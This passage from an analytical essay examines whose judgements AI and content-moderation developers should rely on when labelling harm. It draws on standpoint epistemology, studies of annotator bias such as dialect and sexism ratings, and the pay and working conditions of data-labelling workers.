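The best-known evidence concerns African American English, a family of dialects spoken by many Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues used Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, to compare sentences in the dialect with equivalents in mainstream English. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though the two can mean the same thing in the dialect. The researchers also found that features of the dialect were correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used collections of labelled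 tweets. Classifiers trained on those collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect.

The facts about how people use that sentence show that it isn't an attack, so a rater who flags it as one has misunderstood it. A moderation system trained on such labels would remove Black users' ordinary conversation more often than other people's.

Sap and colleagues also found that raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was probably in African American English. Some of the original labels apparently came from unfamiliarity with the dialect, which supports the first premise. The experiment is weaker evidence for the second premise, because it changed what raters were told and did not compare Black raters with others. Some raters may also have become more lenient because they were afraid of seeming prejudiced. Tweets in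 the dialect can be real insults, so flagging fewer of them is an improvement only if raters still catch the insults.

A second study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), by Sap and another team, helps with this problem because it included both kinds of text. Raters who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely than others to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. More conservative raters showed the same pattern. General leniency or severity would have shifted both ratings in the same direction, so these raters were responding differently to what the posts contained. The difference was also linked to their attitudes, which a developer cannot learn from a demographic form.

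Researchers could look for the same pattern among in-group raters. If these raters flag more coded insults than other raters do, but fewer harmless sentences in their own dialect, being stricter or more lenient overall cannot explain the difference, and the case that they know something the others don't is much stronger.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without contempt, are harder to judge because the same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and hostile from another. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Rebecca Dorn and colleagues collected 109 sentence templates with non-derogatory uses of LGBTQ slurs. Gender-queer raters judged how harmful each would be depending on who wrote it, and the researchers tested five language models against those judgements. The models did worst on texts that appeared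 to come from someone the slur targets. None scored above 0.24 on those texts on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases and gives 1 for a perfect result.

This study treats the in-group's ratings as the truth, so by itself it cannot show that gender-queer raters are more accurate than others. That assumption is reasonable for judging what a word means among the people who use it, because their usage gives it that meaning. It is less secure for judging whether the word does harm, a question that users outside the rating team could help answer.

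Rating AI outputs is more complicated because a chatbot does not belong to any of these groups. A gay rater may be happy to see a reclaimed slur in a friend's message, or in a chatbot's summary of that message, but object when the chatbot greets him with it. Labels collected for social media posts might therefore be a bad guide to how a chatbot should talk.

### Chicago police complaints and a child-welfare tool

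Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, argue that people with relevant life experience can improve evaluations of AI by helping to design them, collect the data and interpret the results. J. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). They draw partly on projects they have worked on, and two of Price's are relevant to whether affected people judge better.

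When someone makes a complaint against the police in Chicago, the person who takes it down assigns it one main category. HRDAG's *Scanning Documents to Uncover Police Violence* explains that if a complainant alleged sexual misconduct during a search, the whole complaint might be filed as "improper search of person", and nobody searching the data for sexual misconduct would find it. The Invisible Institute, a Chicago journalism organisation, went to court to obtain the original text.

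More than 200 volunteers then met weekly for five months to read it. According to Invisible Institute's *Beneath the Surface Launches*, they labelled over 4,000 of the 27,000 complaints from 2011 to 2015, and the team used their labels to train a model called Judy. In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear*, Price reports that the police often understated how serious a complaint was. Incidents that volunteers labelled sexual assault or rape appeared in police summaries as something more routine, such as an inappropriate search.

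The volunteers' labels were better for this purpose. This judgment isn't circular, because anyone can read a complaint and see whether it alleges an assault, though the labels don't show whether the assault happened. It is less clear why the volunteers' labels were better. The police form had room for one main category, while volunteers could mark several kinds of violation. The police also had an interest in milder descriptions. The volunteers included community organisers and human rights specialists, but the published accounts don't compare their labels with those of outsiders who used the same categories, so careful readers from another city might have done as well.

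The volunteers' wider contribution is better evidence that their position mattered. They noticed how often people complained that police had failed to respond to a missing-person report, which the project had not set out to study. HRDAG's *Tech Note* (2025) says the team found over 50 complaints related to missing persons, including one that an officer had closed a case before finding the young person. The project's leader, Trina Reynolds-Tyler, who is from Chicago's South Side, and the journalist Sarah Conway then investigated, and their work won a Pulitzer Prize. This is close to Harding's claim that research questions come from marginal lives. The pattern would have been much harder to find if the volunteers had only been able to mark each complaint "serious" or "not serious".

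The other project examined the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county has used since 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The tool estimates the chance that the county will take a child from home within two years, and converts this to a score from 1 to 20. According to HRDAG's summary of the paper, public involvement helped to correct bias in evaluating the tool, which had wrongly categorised certain families as high risk.

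*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and its partners, shows how that could happen. The tool scores each child, but staff see one result for the household. In the audit's example, a caller reports concern about a five-year-old who scores 5, but a 15-year-old in the same home scores 18, so the family counts as high risk. Under this rule, 33% of Black households in the county's data would count as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Removing juvenile probation records from the model would have only slightly lowered its performance on the developers' own measure, from 0.739 to 0.737. It would also have reduced the share of families with such records that the model labelled high risk by over 10%.

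These are serious criticisms of the tool's design, but they come from an analysis of county records and the model's weights. The audit does not compare families' judgements of cases with those of county staff, so although parents may have helped the auditors ask better questions, the figures can't show that parents would have rated the cases more accurately.

Whether the tool made matters worse is also in dispute. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared decisions before and after its introduction. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the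 tool, so it would be useful for others to repeat the analysis. But their result is compatible with the audit's, because a tool can label Black households high risk more often than others and still lead to a smaller gap than staff produced without it.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that the tool's introduction reduced both false positives and false negatives for Black and White children, as measured by whether the county later removed the child. The audit points out that the tool itself influences removals, so its predictions help produce the outcome that researchers use to test them. This is circular in the same way as letting in-group raters define the truth, except that here the institution's decisions set the standard. If the county removes a child for no good reason after a high score, the prediction will count as correct, whatever the parents know about what happened.

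## Who speaks for a group's standpoint

Suppose a developer relies on disabled people to judge messages like the welcome to the new colleague. It shows both versions to eleven disabled raters. Seven prefer the one that calls her "an inspiration to us all", and four prefer the plain one. One of the four has campaigned for disability rights for ten years and can explain in detail what she thinks is wrong with the compliment. The developer still has to decide whose answer represents the group's standpoint.

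If any member can speak for the group, the developer could have hired one disabled contractor instead of eleven. If the majority speaks for it, "inspiration" leads seven to four, and the developer needs a sample large and random enough to confirm that. If only people who have achieved a critical understanding can speak for it, the developer should look for people like the campaigner, and the count matters much less.

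### One member's word

Taking any member's word makes sense only if members' judgements are more or less interchangeable. Critics such as Susan Hekman and Susan Haack accused standpoint theorists of assuming this, a charge usually called essentialism. In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, Tilton and Toole distinguish two forms of the assumption. In the biological form, women think alike because they share some natural property. Tilton and Toole reply that standpoint theorists largely avoided this view, and that the early ones were horrified when readers attributed it to them.

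The other form, which appeals to shared experience, is harder to dismiss. Hartsock argued from women's common role in the division of labour, but a woman who employs a housekeeper has a different role from the woman who cleans for her. Tilton and Toole think the same difficulty applies to the "shared angle of vision" that Collins attributed to Black women, although Collins allowed for differences among them.

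According to the achievement thesis, people work out a standpoint together from their different experiences, so they need not all have had the same experience. But then one person's first reaction is not yet the standpoint, and a developer cannot learn the group's standpoint by asking whoever is available.

Someone who is available to speak for a group is likely to be unusual within it. In a 2020 essay, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes how Helen, a freelance journalist, offered him a story she had been planning, because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor on track for tenure, and he had not grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. His parents had entered the United States under rules that favoured skilled workers, which helped him get into advanced classes at school and then into university. He points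 out that about 112,000 Nigerian-Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. If he had grown up in the neighbourhood Helen was imagining, he and Helen would probably never have been on the phone together.

Táíwò warns that habitual deference to the people asked to represent a group leads to "elite capture", in which the group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. He thinks this can happen without bad faith, because the schools, employers and immigration rules that determine who can be consulted have already selected people whose lives differ from those of the rest of the group.

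Recruitment also filters who becomes a rater. A disabled contractor on a freelance platform has a computer and a reliable connection, and she may have passed a test of agreement with the company's researchers. She might know a great deal about being patronised by colleagues but very little about living in a care home. A developer that hires her and considers disability covered makes the same mistake as Helen.

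Táíwò instead proposes changing who is in the room and what they can do there. His example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch to river water in 2014 was Black, like many of the residents the water poisoned. Within a month, residents were reporting discoloured water with an alarming smell, but the state's environmental agency said it was safe. Residents then worked with scientists who had laboratories, gave their neighbours sample kits and showed that the agency's report on lead, which had left out two contaminated samples, was wrong. They noticed the problem through experience and identified it through testing, without anyone having to treat one resident as the voice of the city.

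### Weighing a judgement without deferring to it

*Epistemic Solidarity and Deference* (2024), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that solidarity with oppressed groups may sometimes require deference, which means accepting another person's judgement in place of one's own. It quotes an advocate for autistic people who says that anyone acting on behalf of a population has "an obligation to defer to the leadership" of those directly affected. The advocate is talking about who should set policy. Someone could agree because people have a right to a say in rules that govern them, without believing that autistic people always judge such rules more accurately.

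Other philosophers defend deference as a way to reach the truth. Tilton and Toole discuss a case from Pearlman and Williams, in which a non-binary person says it is harmful to mark all-gender toilets with pictures of mermaids or aliens. Pearlman and Williams hold that a listener who isn't non-binary ought to accept this even if the speaker gives no reasons, because members of a marginalised group have more expertise about their experiences as members.

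Tilton and Toole reply by distinguishing two kinds of deference. Most people defer to climate scientists because they lack the time to study the climate, though they could learn what the scientists know. In "pure" deference, a person accepts a judgement because the truth is out of her reach in principle. Tilton and Toole think standpoint theory would require pure deference only if outsiders could never understand oppression, and they think outsiders can.

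Tilton and Toole also think that habitual deference makes people worse at judging. A listener who accepts that the mermaid sign is harmful without learning why can't explain the conclusion to others and probably won't recognise a similar harm on a form or in a joke. In their view, she should give the testimony "special weight" and then ask about the reasons. They would treat unwelcome testimony the same way, and they warn against assuming that a marginalised person who rejects a progressive consensus has simply absorbed the dominant ideology. The seven raters who like the "inspiration" message should therefore be asked for their reasons, just as the campaigner should.

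A developer cannot discuss every label with the rater who gave it, so it will rely on raters much as the public relies on climate scientists, which Tilton and Toole's argument allows. But a label of "harmful" doesn't include the rater's reasons, and the developer would need to collect reasons for at least some labels, especially surprising ones, before it could follow Tilton and Toole's recommendation.

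### A vote among the people affected

Bright (2024), in *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology*, defines a group's standpoint as the view that would win a hypothetical vote among everyone who is both marginalised and affected by the question. According to Milanovich, who criticises the proposal, Bright follows the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who objected to "car window sociology", the knowledge someone gains about a neighbourhood by driving through it. To learn what people think, a researcher has to investigate what they do and say. A leader who speaks for them should present their view, as a good union representative would, even if she privately disagrees.

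Bright developed this view as an alternative to the achievement thesis. If people have to achieve a standpoint, somebody must decide what counts as achieving it, and he fears that achieving it will mean coming to agree "with what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". A developer whose own staff dislike the "inspiration" message could consult eleven disabled people and still listen only to the campaigner, who agrees with the staff. It could justify this by declaring that the campaigner has a standpoint and that the other seven raters have not thought hard enough.

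Bright also argues that, under conditions often met in real cases of oppression, the majority deserves deference because it is likely to be right. Here he relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne also uses. Suppose eleven people vote independently on a question with a correct answer, and each has a probability p of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

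P = Σ C(11, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(11 − k), summed from k = 6 to k = 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of eleven. If p is 60%, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If p is 40%, it is right only about 25% of the time, and the developer would do better to ask one voter at random.

Members may well be right more often than not about matters they have more experience of and stronger reasons to understand. But their votes are less likely to be independent, because people who share a community often share sources. Suppose that on half of all questions the eleven voters repeat one popular source, which is right 60% of the time. Their majority is then right about 68% of the time overall, and adding more voters could not raise that above 80%.

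Milanovich replies that an entire group can absorb the ideology that oppresses it. In one of Milanovich's examples, from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, a woman in rural India whose husband beats her believes, after talking with her community, that this is a normal part of marriage. A vote in that community might confirm her belief, and Bright's leader would have to present the result as the women's standpoint. Milanovich quotes the philosopher Alison Jaggar, who wrote in 1983 that a feminist standpoint is "not discovered by surveying the beliefs and attitudes of women". In Condorcet's terms, ideology can push p below one half, and voting then makes error more likely.

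Milanovich also answers the worry about dogmatism. People can achieve a standpoint without accepting a fixed list of propositions, because the analysis stays open to revision. If it doesn't fit the experience of the group's members, it fails as an account of their situation. An academic who follows this rule could not simply announce what disabled people ought to think.

Neither philosopher fully answers the other's objection. The case from India shows that a majority can be badly wrong, but anyone who overrules a majority needs evidence beyond her own disagreement that it is wrong. Milanovich accepts that nobody has an undistorted position from which to supply that evidence. For some questions, such as whether savings advice would make a claimant lose her benefits, a developer can check the facts and estimate how often members are right. It is much harder to check whether "an inspiration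 to us all" is patronising, so the choice between a vote and a critical understanding matters most for questions like that.

A developer that follows Bright should recruit more than eleven members, choose them at random, and keep those who disagree with its staff. If 60% of disabled people dislike the "inspiration" message, a random sample of eleven will have a majority against it only about 75% of the time, by the same calculation as before. The seven-to-four result could easily have come from a population that leans the other way. With 101 people, the sample's majority would match the population's about 98% of the time.

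### Training rather than membership

In *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, Toole (2023) compares achieving a standpoint with becoming an expert. She starts from epistemic peers, people who are equally likely to be right about a question. Two friends are peers if they have been right equally often when dividing restaurant bills in their heads. If one of them has not seen the bill, or has drunk too much wine to add it up, the other has an advantage. An advantage can come from having more evidence or from reasoning better with it.

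Training can provide both. A patient with a flushed face, a fast heartbeat and anxiety may think she has panic attacks, while her doctor suspects high blood pressure from the same symptoms. Toole argues that consciousness-raising, in which people compare their experiences and look for patterns, works in a similar way. Someone who has learned the concept of colourism, prejudice in favour of lighter skin, may notice that light-skinned Black actresses appear on more magazine covers than dark-skinned ones, a pattern that others miss. On this account, a rater who had achieved a standpoint could apply what she learned to outputs unlike any she had seen before.

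But doctors can confirm a suspicion by measuring the patient's blood pressure. Astrologers also spend years learning concepts and noticing patterns that other people miss, and their training does not make them right. Consciousness-raising has no agreed way of telling when it has worked. In *Consciousness-Raising*, Lobo describes the methodology as "highly contested", and Toole leaves open how to identify people who have a standpoint. She offers one clear case as a starting point, the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian feminists active from about 1974 to 1980 who drew attention to failings in both the white-led feminist movement and the male-dominated Black nationalist one.

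If training is what matters, people outside a group might be able to complete it. Tilton defends this possibility against the view that people in dominant positions can never overcome their ignorance of other people's oppression. That view follows from two claims. The first, which Tilton rejects, is that only members of a marginalised group can achieve its standpoint. The second is that people without the standpoint cannot understand matters of real importance.

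Her evidence comes from two white feminists of the 1970s. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller published an influential analysis of rape as a way of controlling women, but she repeated the myth that Black men are especially likely to commit rape. Gerda Lerner had already criticised that myth in 1972 and explained how it supported a second myth, about the sexual morals of Black women. Since Lerner was also white, being white did not make Brownmiller's mistake inevitable.

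One such case shows that outsiders can succeed, but not how often they do. Tilton expects them to find it harder, because their own lives give them less evidence and less incentive. She also takes seriously the philosopher Mariana Ortega's warning about "loving, knowing ignorance", which describes white feminists who read and cite women of colour with the best intentions and still misunderstand them. An outsider like this could rate AI outputs confidently but unreliably.

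A developer recruiting people with an achieved understanding would look at what they have done. It might approach someone who has answered calls on a harassment helpline for years, whatever her own background. Tilton notes that outsiders can fairly easily assess whether someone has done relevant work, though such work is only partial evidence that she has achieved a standpoint.

A test would be more direct, but it could shut out the people the developer most wants to reach. *Standpoints, Knowledge, and Power* (2025) raises this problem for proposals to give better-informed citizens more political say, since tests of political and economic knowledge would probably disproportionately disempower marginalised groups. A rater test that asked for a definition of "ableism" would also favour graduates. The developer could instead show candidates unfamiliar messages and ask who might object and why.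 Somebody would still have to mark the answers, so Bright's worry about who decides would remain.

### How annotation researchers describe Harding's view

Researchers who study raters sometimes attribute a much stronger claim to standpoint theory. *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence* (Abercrombie, Vitsakis et al., 2024) cites Harding (1991) for the claim that only people with relevant lived experience can recognise subtle abuse such as microaggressions. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis et al., 2024), a larger study from the same project, repeats the claim in nearly the same words.

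Tilton points out that Harding explicitly denied in 1991 that people need to occupy a marginalised position to achieve the corresponding standpoint. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual view is that marginalised people's position makes it "more possible" for them than for others to notice certain things.

The misreading is understandable because, as Tilton shows, Harding often wrote of starting "from the perspective of women's lives", which makes a standpoint sound like something only women could have. Some other theorists do require membership of the group. The philosopher Sharon Crasnow, for example, calls marginalisation necessary but not sufficient for epistemic privilege.

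The difference affects who can be a rater. If only people with lived experience could recognise subtle sexism, a developer would have to discard the labels of a male moderator who had handled harassment complaints for ten years, without checking how good they were. Harding's version would let him show that his labels were good. Both groups of researchers also write that people with minoritised identities are "best placed" to recognise gender-based violence. This comparative claim is enough to justify recruiting more people with those identities.

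### Activists and crowd workers

In 2016 Zeerak Waseem tried recruiting raters based on their activism. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled nearly 7,000 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither, as did workers from a crowdsourcing site. The activists applied a list of tests for hate speech and could skip tweets they were unsure about. Waseem included the label "both" because racism and sexism together can amount to something different from either alone.

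Waseem found that crowd workers were more likely than activists to label a tweet as hate speech, though one might expect the opposite. Models trained on the activists' labels also performed better than models trained on the crowd's.

This fits the idea that training helps people tell hateful tweets from merely crude ones. But the better performance may only show that the activists applied their criteria consistently, because a model learns consistent labels more easily whether or not they are correct. The study had no standard of harm independent of both groups. It also had no separate group of women or Black raters who were not activists, so it cannot distinguish what the activists had learned through politics from what they knew through their social location.

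In a 2024 paper, Waseem and colleagues argued that treating every rater's view as valid suits some subjective tasks but may be wrong for hate speech, because it gives equal standing to every position on racism and sexism. They wanted researchers to separate hate from offence and to base their work on theory. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to prefer raters who understand the theory, and also has to defend the choice of theory.

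### What attitude surveys add

Activism is a rough sign of what a person believes. Other researchers have measured raters' beliefs directly, hoping that these would predict labels better than demographics do. The 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, which linked racist beliefs to ratings of anti-Black posts and African American English, had 641 people rate the same 15 posts to show how they divided over each one. It then tested whether the pattern held across more texts by having 173 people rate nearly 600 posts between them. People with more traditional values also found vulgar language more offensive, so beliefs unrelated to race affected the ratings too.

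Abercrombie and colleagues ran a similar study on sexism. They recruited 41 British workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel 400 posts, with up to ten labels per post. The workers first answered two short surveys. One measured right-wing authoritarianism, which involves support for tradition and cultural conservatism. The other measured social dominance orientation, the belief that some groups should rank above others.

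Neither score correlated significantly with how often people labelled posts sexist. White raters used the label more often, but this was one of five demographic comparisons, and a single p-value of 0.02 among five is weak evidence. The reported correlations and p-values also imply that the demographic tests used only about 20 raters and the attitude tests about 14.

Jiang and colleagues then collected a larger set of 1,600 items, labelled by 43 British workers, with up to 23 labels per item. They added a survey of hostile neosexism, which covers opposition to policies meant to help women and the belief that feminism has put men at an unfair disadvantage. Their statistical model gave each worker a separate baseline and compared workers who scored high or low on each survey with those who scored in the middle.

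| Raters compared | Odds of labelling an item sexist or misogynistic | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|
| High v. moderate authoritarianism | About 14 times | Yes |
| Very high v. moderate authoritarianism | About 2 times | No |
| High v. moderate social dominance | About 0.2 times | Yes |
| High v. moderate hostile neosexism | About 0.2 times | Yes |
| Men v. women | About 3 times | No |

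The results for social dominance and neosexism fit the idea that people overlook sexism that matches their own beliefs. The result for authoritarianism is more surprising. Jiang and colleagues suggest that authoritarian attitudes go with "benevolent" sexism, which treats women as precious and in need of protection. A man who thinks women should be shielded from swearing might label a crude post sexist for reasons feminists would not share. Flagging many posts is therefore poor evidence that a rater has a feminist standpoint.

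These estimates are fragile because, with about 40 raters, a few unusual people can change the result. The plausible effect of high authoritarianism ranges from about twice the odds to nearly 90 times, and the effect was not significant among people with the highest scores. High social dominance was associated with fewer flags in this study but with more in the pilot, though the pilot correlation was not significant.

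Agreement was also barely better than chance, at 0.02 on a coefficient similar to Fleiss's kappa. The model shows which raters flagged more often, but not whether raters with similar attitudes flagged the same items. Sap and colleagues' result is stronger evidence that attitudes affect how people read a text, because the raters who were lenient about anti-Black posts were strict about the dialect.

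### When the choice of raters settles the answer

Whether a developer would get better labels by screening out people with high neosexism scores depends on what the raters are judging. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Quotas for women on company boards are unfair to men." The survey used to score the raters already includes questions about opinions like this one. In a hypothetical pool of 200 people, 80 of the 100 with low scores call the sentence sexist, as do 20 of the 100 with high scores, so the full pool is evenly split. If the developer keeps only the low scorers, 80% call the sentence sexist, but the developer has learned nothing about the sentence because it selected raters for disagreeing with such opinions.

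Suppose the chatbot repeats a coded insult for women used on a misogynistic forum. The survey does not mention the insult, and its meaning is clear from the forum's posts. If low scorers recognise the insult more often and do not also flag harmless slang from the same forum, their attitudes correlate with an ability that anyone can check. A developer would then have a reason to prefer them as labellers for such outputs, but still not for arguments about quotas.

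Researchers can miss this difference when they measure accuracy as agreement with experts. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, in which crowd workers who scored lower on benevolent sexism agreed more often with expert annotators about misogynistic posts. Those workers may have understood the posts better, but if the experts also scored low on benevolent sexism, the two groups might have agreed because they shared an outlook, as two conservative groups would.

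Ignoring politics when recruiting workers does not produce a neutral pool either. Jiang and colleagues selected workers only for experience, approval ratings and location, yet on average those workers leaned towards social dominance and hostile neosexism. Their majority vote would have carried those leanings into the labels.

A developer that wants activists' knowledge without assuming their conclusions could recruit both activists and non-activists from the group. It could first compare their judgements on outputs whose meaning or effects it can check independently. If the activists do better, their judgement deserves more trust on similar outputs. No such check settles the disagreement over the "inspiration" message, so the developer would have to ask the campaigner and the seven who disagree with her for their reasons.

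## How instructions and working conditions limit raters, and attempts to change the task

A disability campaigner can explain what is wrong with calling a colleague an inspiration, but she can't record that explanation if her task is only to choose answer A or answer B. The case for giving more weight to affected groups' ratings rests on the assumption that ratings can express what raters know. Whether they can depends on the form raters fill in and on what happens to them if the client dislikes their answers.

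### What a label leaves out

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. If both versions of the welcome message described the new colleague as "confined to a wheelchair", a rater who objected to the phrase would still have to choose one, and the label would record only which version she disliked less. A box marked "harmful" would at least let her object to both.

In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) offer a way to classify what goes missing. Drawing on feminist epistemology, they argue that values are "situated", meaning that what fairness requires, for example, depends on who is judging and in what circumstances. Their main example is hate speech. One group may read "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems" as hateful, while another reads it as a political opinion. Hatred can also take different forms, from a racial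 slur to a mild remark that certain people don't belong in a community. Two people who agree that a remark is hateful may still disagree about whether freedom of speech matters more.

A rater could therefore label the mild remark "acceptable" because they missed the hostility, because they noticed it and thought it was fair comment, or because they found it hateful but would allow it anyway. Standpoint theory gives a developer much more reason to doubt the rater who missed the hostility than to overrule one who saw it and puts free speech first. Arzberger and colleagues accept that a situation involves nearly infinite factors, so no form could record everything relevant. They also think people find it hard to put their values into words without time to reflect or discuss, which most rating tasks don't allow.

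### Why raters guess what the client wants

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied people who label and collect data for AI through three online platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They read 210 sets of instructions and interviewed 41 workers, six managers and eight clients. They conclude that clients use instructions to impose preset categories on the data, and that workers who badly need the income have little choice but to obey.

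Earlier fieldwork by Miceli and other researchers shows in more detail how this happens. In 2019 they visited two image-labelling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and described them in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020). The Buenos Aires company mainly employed young people from very poor neighbourhoods, at the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia company paid its workers, nearly all of them refugees from the Middle East, by the picture.

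One client asked the Sofia team to label the ethnicity of faces in photographs as Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". A worker from Damascus would have had to call most of her own relatives Caucasian or choose a label that fitted even worse. Yet the project's manager told the researchers "Everything is clear!" and said no worker had asked him about it. When the team was unsure about a label, it asked the client, and the company's founder said, "We usually obey everything that they say."

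Clients still influenced workers who were free to choose their own categories. A potential client of the Buenos Aires company sent a video of a petrol station and let the team invent categories for the vehicles. The workers found this harder than expected, and a quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most. A reviewer recalled an earlier project on which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had "been wrong all along".

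These companies labelled images, but raters of chatbot answers face similar pressures. If every example of "harmful" in the instructions is a slur, a rater will reasonably conclude that patronising compliments don't count. Gold labels add to the pressure because she can't tell which items are tests. If she thinks the client's staff like the "inspiration" message, she is safest choosing it every time, even if only one item in 20 is a test.

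Piece rates discourage raters from thinking for long about each item. At 10 cents an item, a rater who spends 30 seconds on each earns $12 an hour. If she spends three minutes on each, working out who might object and why, she earns $2 an hour.

Raters also have reason to worry about losing work. For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers technology companies often hire in the Global South. They excluded 46.8%, a rate they describe as in line with previous research. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), researchers screened for people who might be using AI to do the task and flagged 38% of those who began. One warning sign was selecting and copying text, which a rater would also do when copying an unfamiliar phrase into a dictionary.

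The same study also included a check that does not penalise unusual opinions. Each set of 30 posts contained three items with instructions to choose a particular label, and the researchers excluded a rater's labels from the analysis if she got two of them wrong. An inattentive rater will probably fail this check, but one who sees something the researchers missed can pass easily. Developers can therefore use such items to catch careless work instead of testing whether raters agree with the developers' own staff.

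It is not known how much the pressure changes ratings of chatbots. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the preferences in their instructions or their own values. A developer could test this by giving the same items to two randomly chosen groups and guaranteeing one group that disagreeing with the staff won't affect its pay or future work. If disabled raters in the protected group disagreed with the staff more often than those in the other group, some of their usual agreement would have come from caution.

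### The case for tight instructions

Many of the workers in Buenos Aires and Sofia wanted clearer instructions. They had good reason to want to know the rules in advance, since clients could reject their labels. They found the job easier with simple tools and fewer categories, especially when deadlines were short, and tended to feel overwhelmed without them. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* acknowledges that the hierarchy guided workers as well as constraining them.

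Röttger and colleagues found that clear rules also make labels more consistent, and consistency matters to users too. If two people post the same joke, whether a moderator removes each post should not depend on which rater saw it.

Written instructions give critics something to examine, but they make a company accountable only if people outside it can read them and compare them with the result. Accountability through written rules worked poorly at the companies Miceli and her colleagues visited, where a label could pass through annotators, reviewers, team leaders, quality analysts and the client without anyone recording why it had changed. Companies that train chatbots are no easier to check. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can measure whether models behave as the instructions to raters specified, because the industry keeps its methods closed.

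Written rules can still leave out some harms, so a developer could give raters a paid option to report problems the rules don't cover.

### What raters can see as workers

Hartsock and the Marxists before her thought people can learn how a system works from the labour they do in it. Raters do work that most chatbot users never see. They know which labels they guessed, how little time they had, and which questions a team leader didn't want to hear. A developer who sees only a high rate of agreement can't tell whether the raters reached the same judgement independently or a manager told them all what to answer.

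Their position also keeps them from knowing some things. The man who managed the face project in Sofia also ran one on damaged cars, and he did not know what product the pictures were for. The factory workers in Wylie's example were in a similar position.

Most of the workers in these interviews did not criticise the system. They described the labels as self-evident. The researchers call this "naturalization", meaning that people come to see an imposed category as how things are. A sceptic could object that a car door is obvious to anyone, and that complaints and the absence of complaints shouldn't both count as evidence that clients impose their views. The objection is convincing for car doors but less so for the list of ethnicities. The interviews can't settle the matter, because the company in Sofia had proposed whom to interview and many workers spoke too little English to explain themselves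 fully.

To achieve a standpoint, raters would have to compare experiences and work out how the system operates. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) mention one attempt to support this. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers frame their own research questions and investigate their working conditions.

This kind of standpoint would be useful for judging some outputs. A contractor in Nairobi whose software times every click may be very good at judging a chatbot's advice to a manager who wants to monitor staff. But her job teaches her nothing in particular about how the boiler joke affects a Polish accountant, or how "an inspiration to us all" sounds to someone who uses a wheelchair. She may share the prejudices about disabled people that are common in her city. A company therefore cannot assume that hiring poor workers amounts to consulting marginalised people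 in general.

### Asking raters where a judgement comes from

Some researchers have tried changing the task so that raters can record more of what they know. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, call their version "reflexive annotating". They recruited 30 people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific and first asked them about their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. Participants then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they returned to the texts, highlighted the passages that seemed fair or unfair, marked which parts of their background had influenced them, and explained how. Five participants later gave hour-long interviews.

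One woman first described the job advertisement as "very fair", but on reflection noticed that it asked for native English speakers, which would exclude fluent bilingual people. An ordinary rating task would have recorded only her first answer. Another participant wrote that she had no first-hand understanding of disability and tended to overlook disabled people's needs. A developer could use this statement to decide which of her ratings to rely on.

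A beauty advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One Black woman wrote that this made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. Another objected that the advertisement assumed darker skin was inferior. In a vote, the two would have cancelled each other out, but their comments show that the first was describing how the text made her feel and the second was making a claim about what it implied.

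The explanations were not always so clear. One participant criticised the same kind of advertising for excluding people on low incomes, but marked gender as the relevant part of her background. Another said in an interview that she had left out her approval of a passage because she thought it was obvious.

Some people found the exercise painful. A man of mixed heritage said that thinking back to his childhood could be emotional, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. A third participant was uncomfortable until she was assured that Prolific would not share her data. Her concern was reasonable, since several details about someone's background can together identify them even without a name. Others wrote almost nothing, including one man whose explanation was only the word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a decision to hold back, but a hurried or confused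 worker might have written the same thing.

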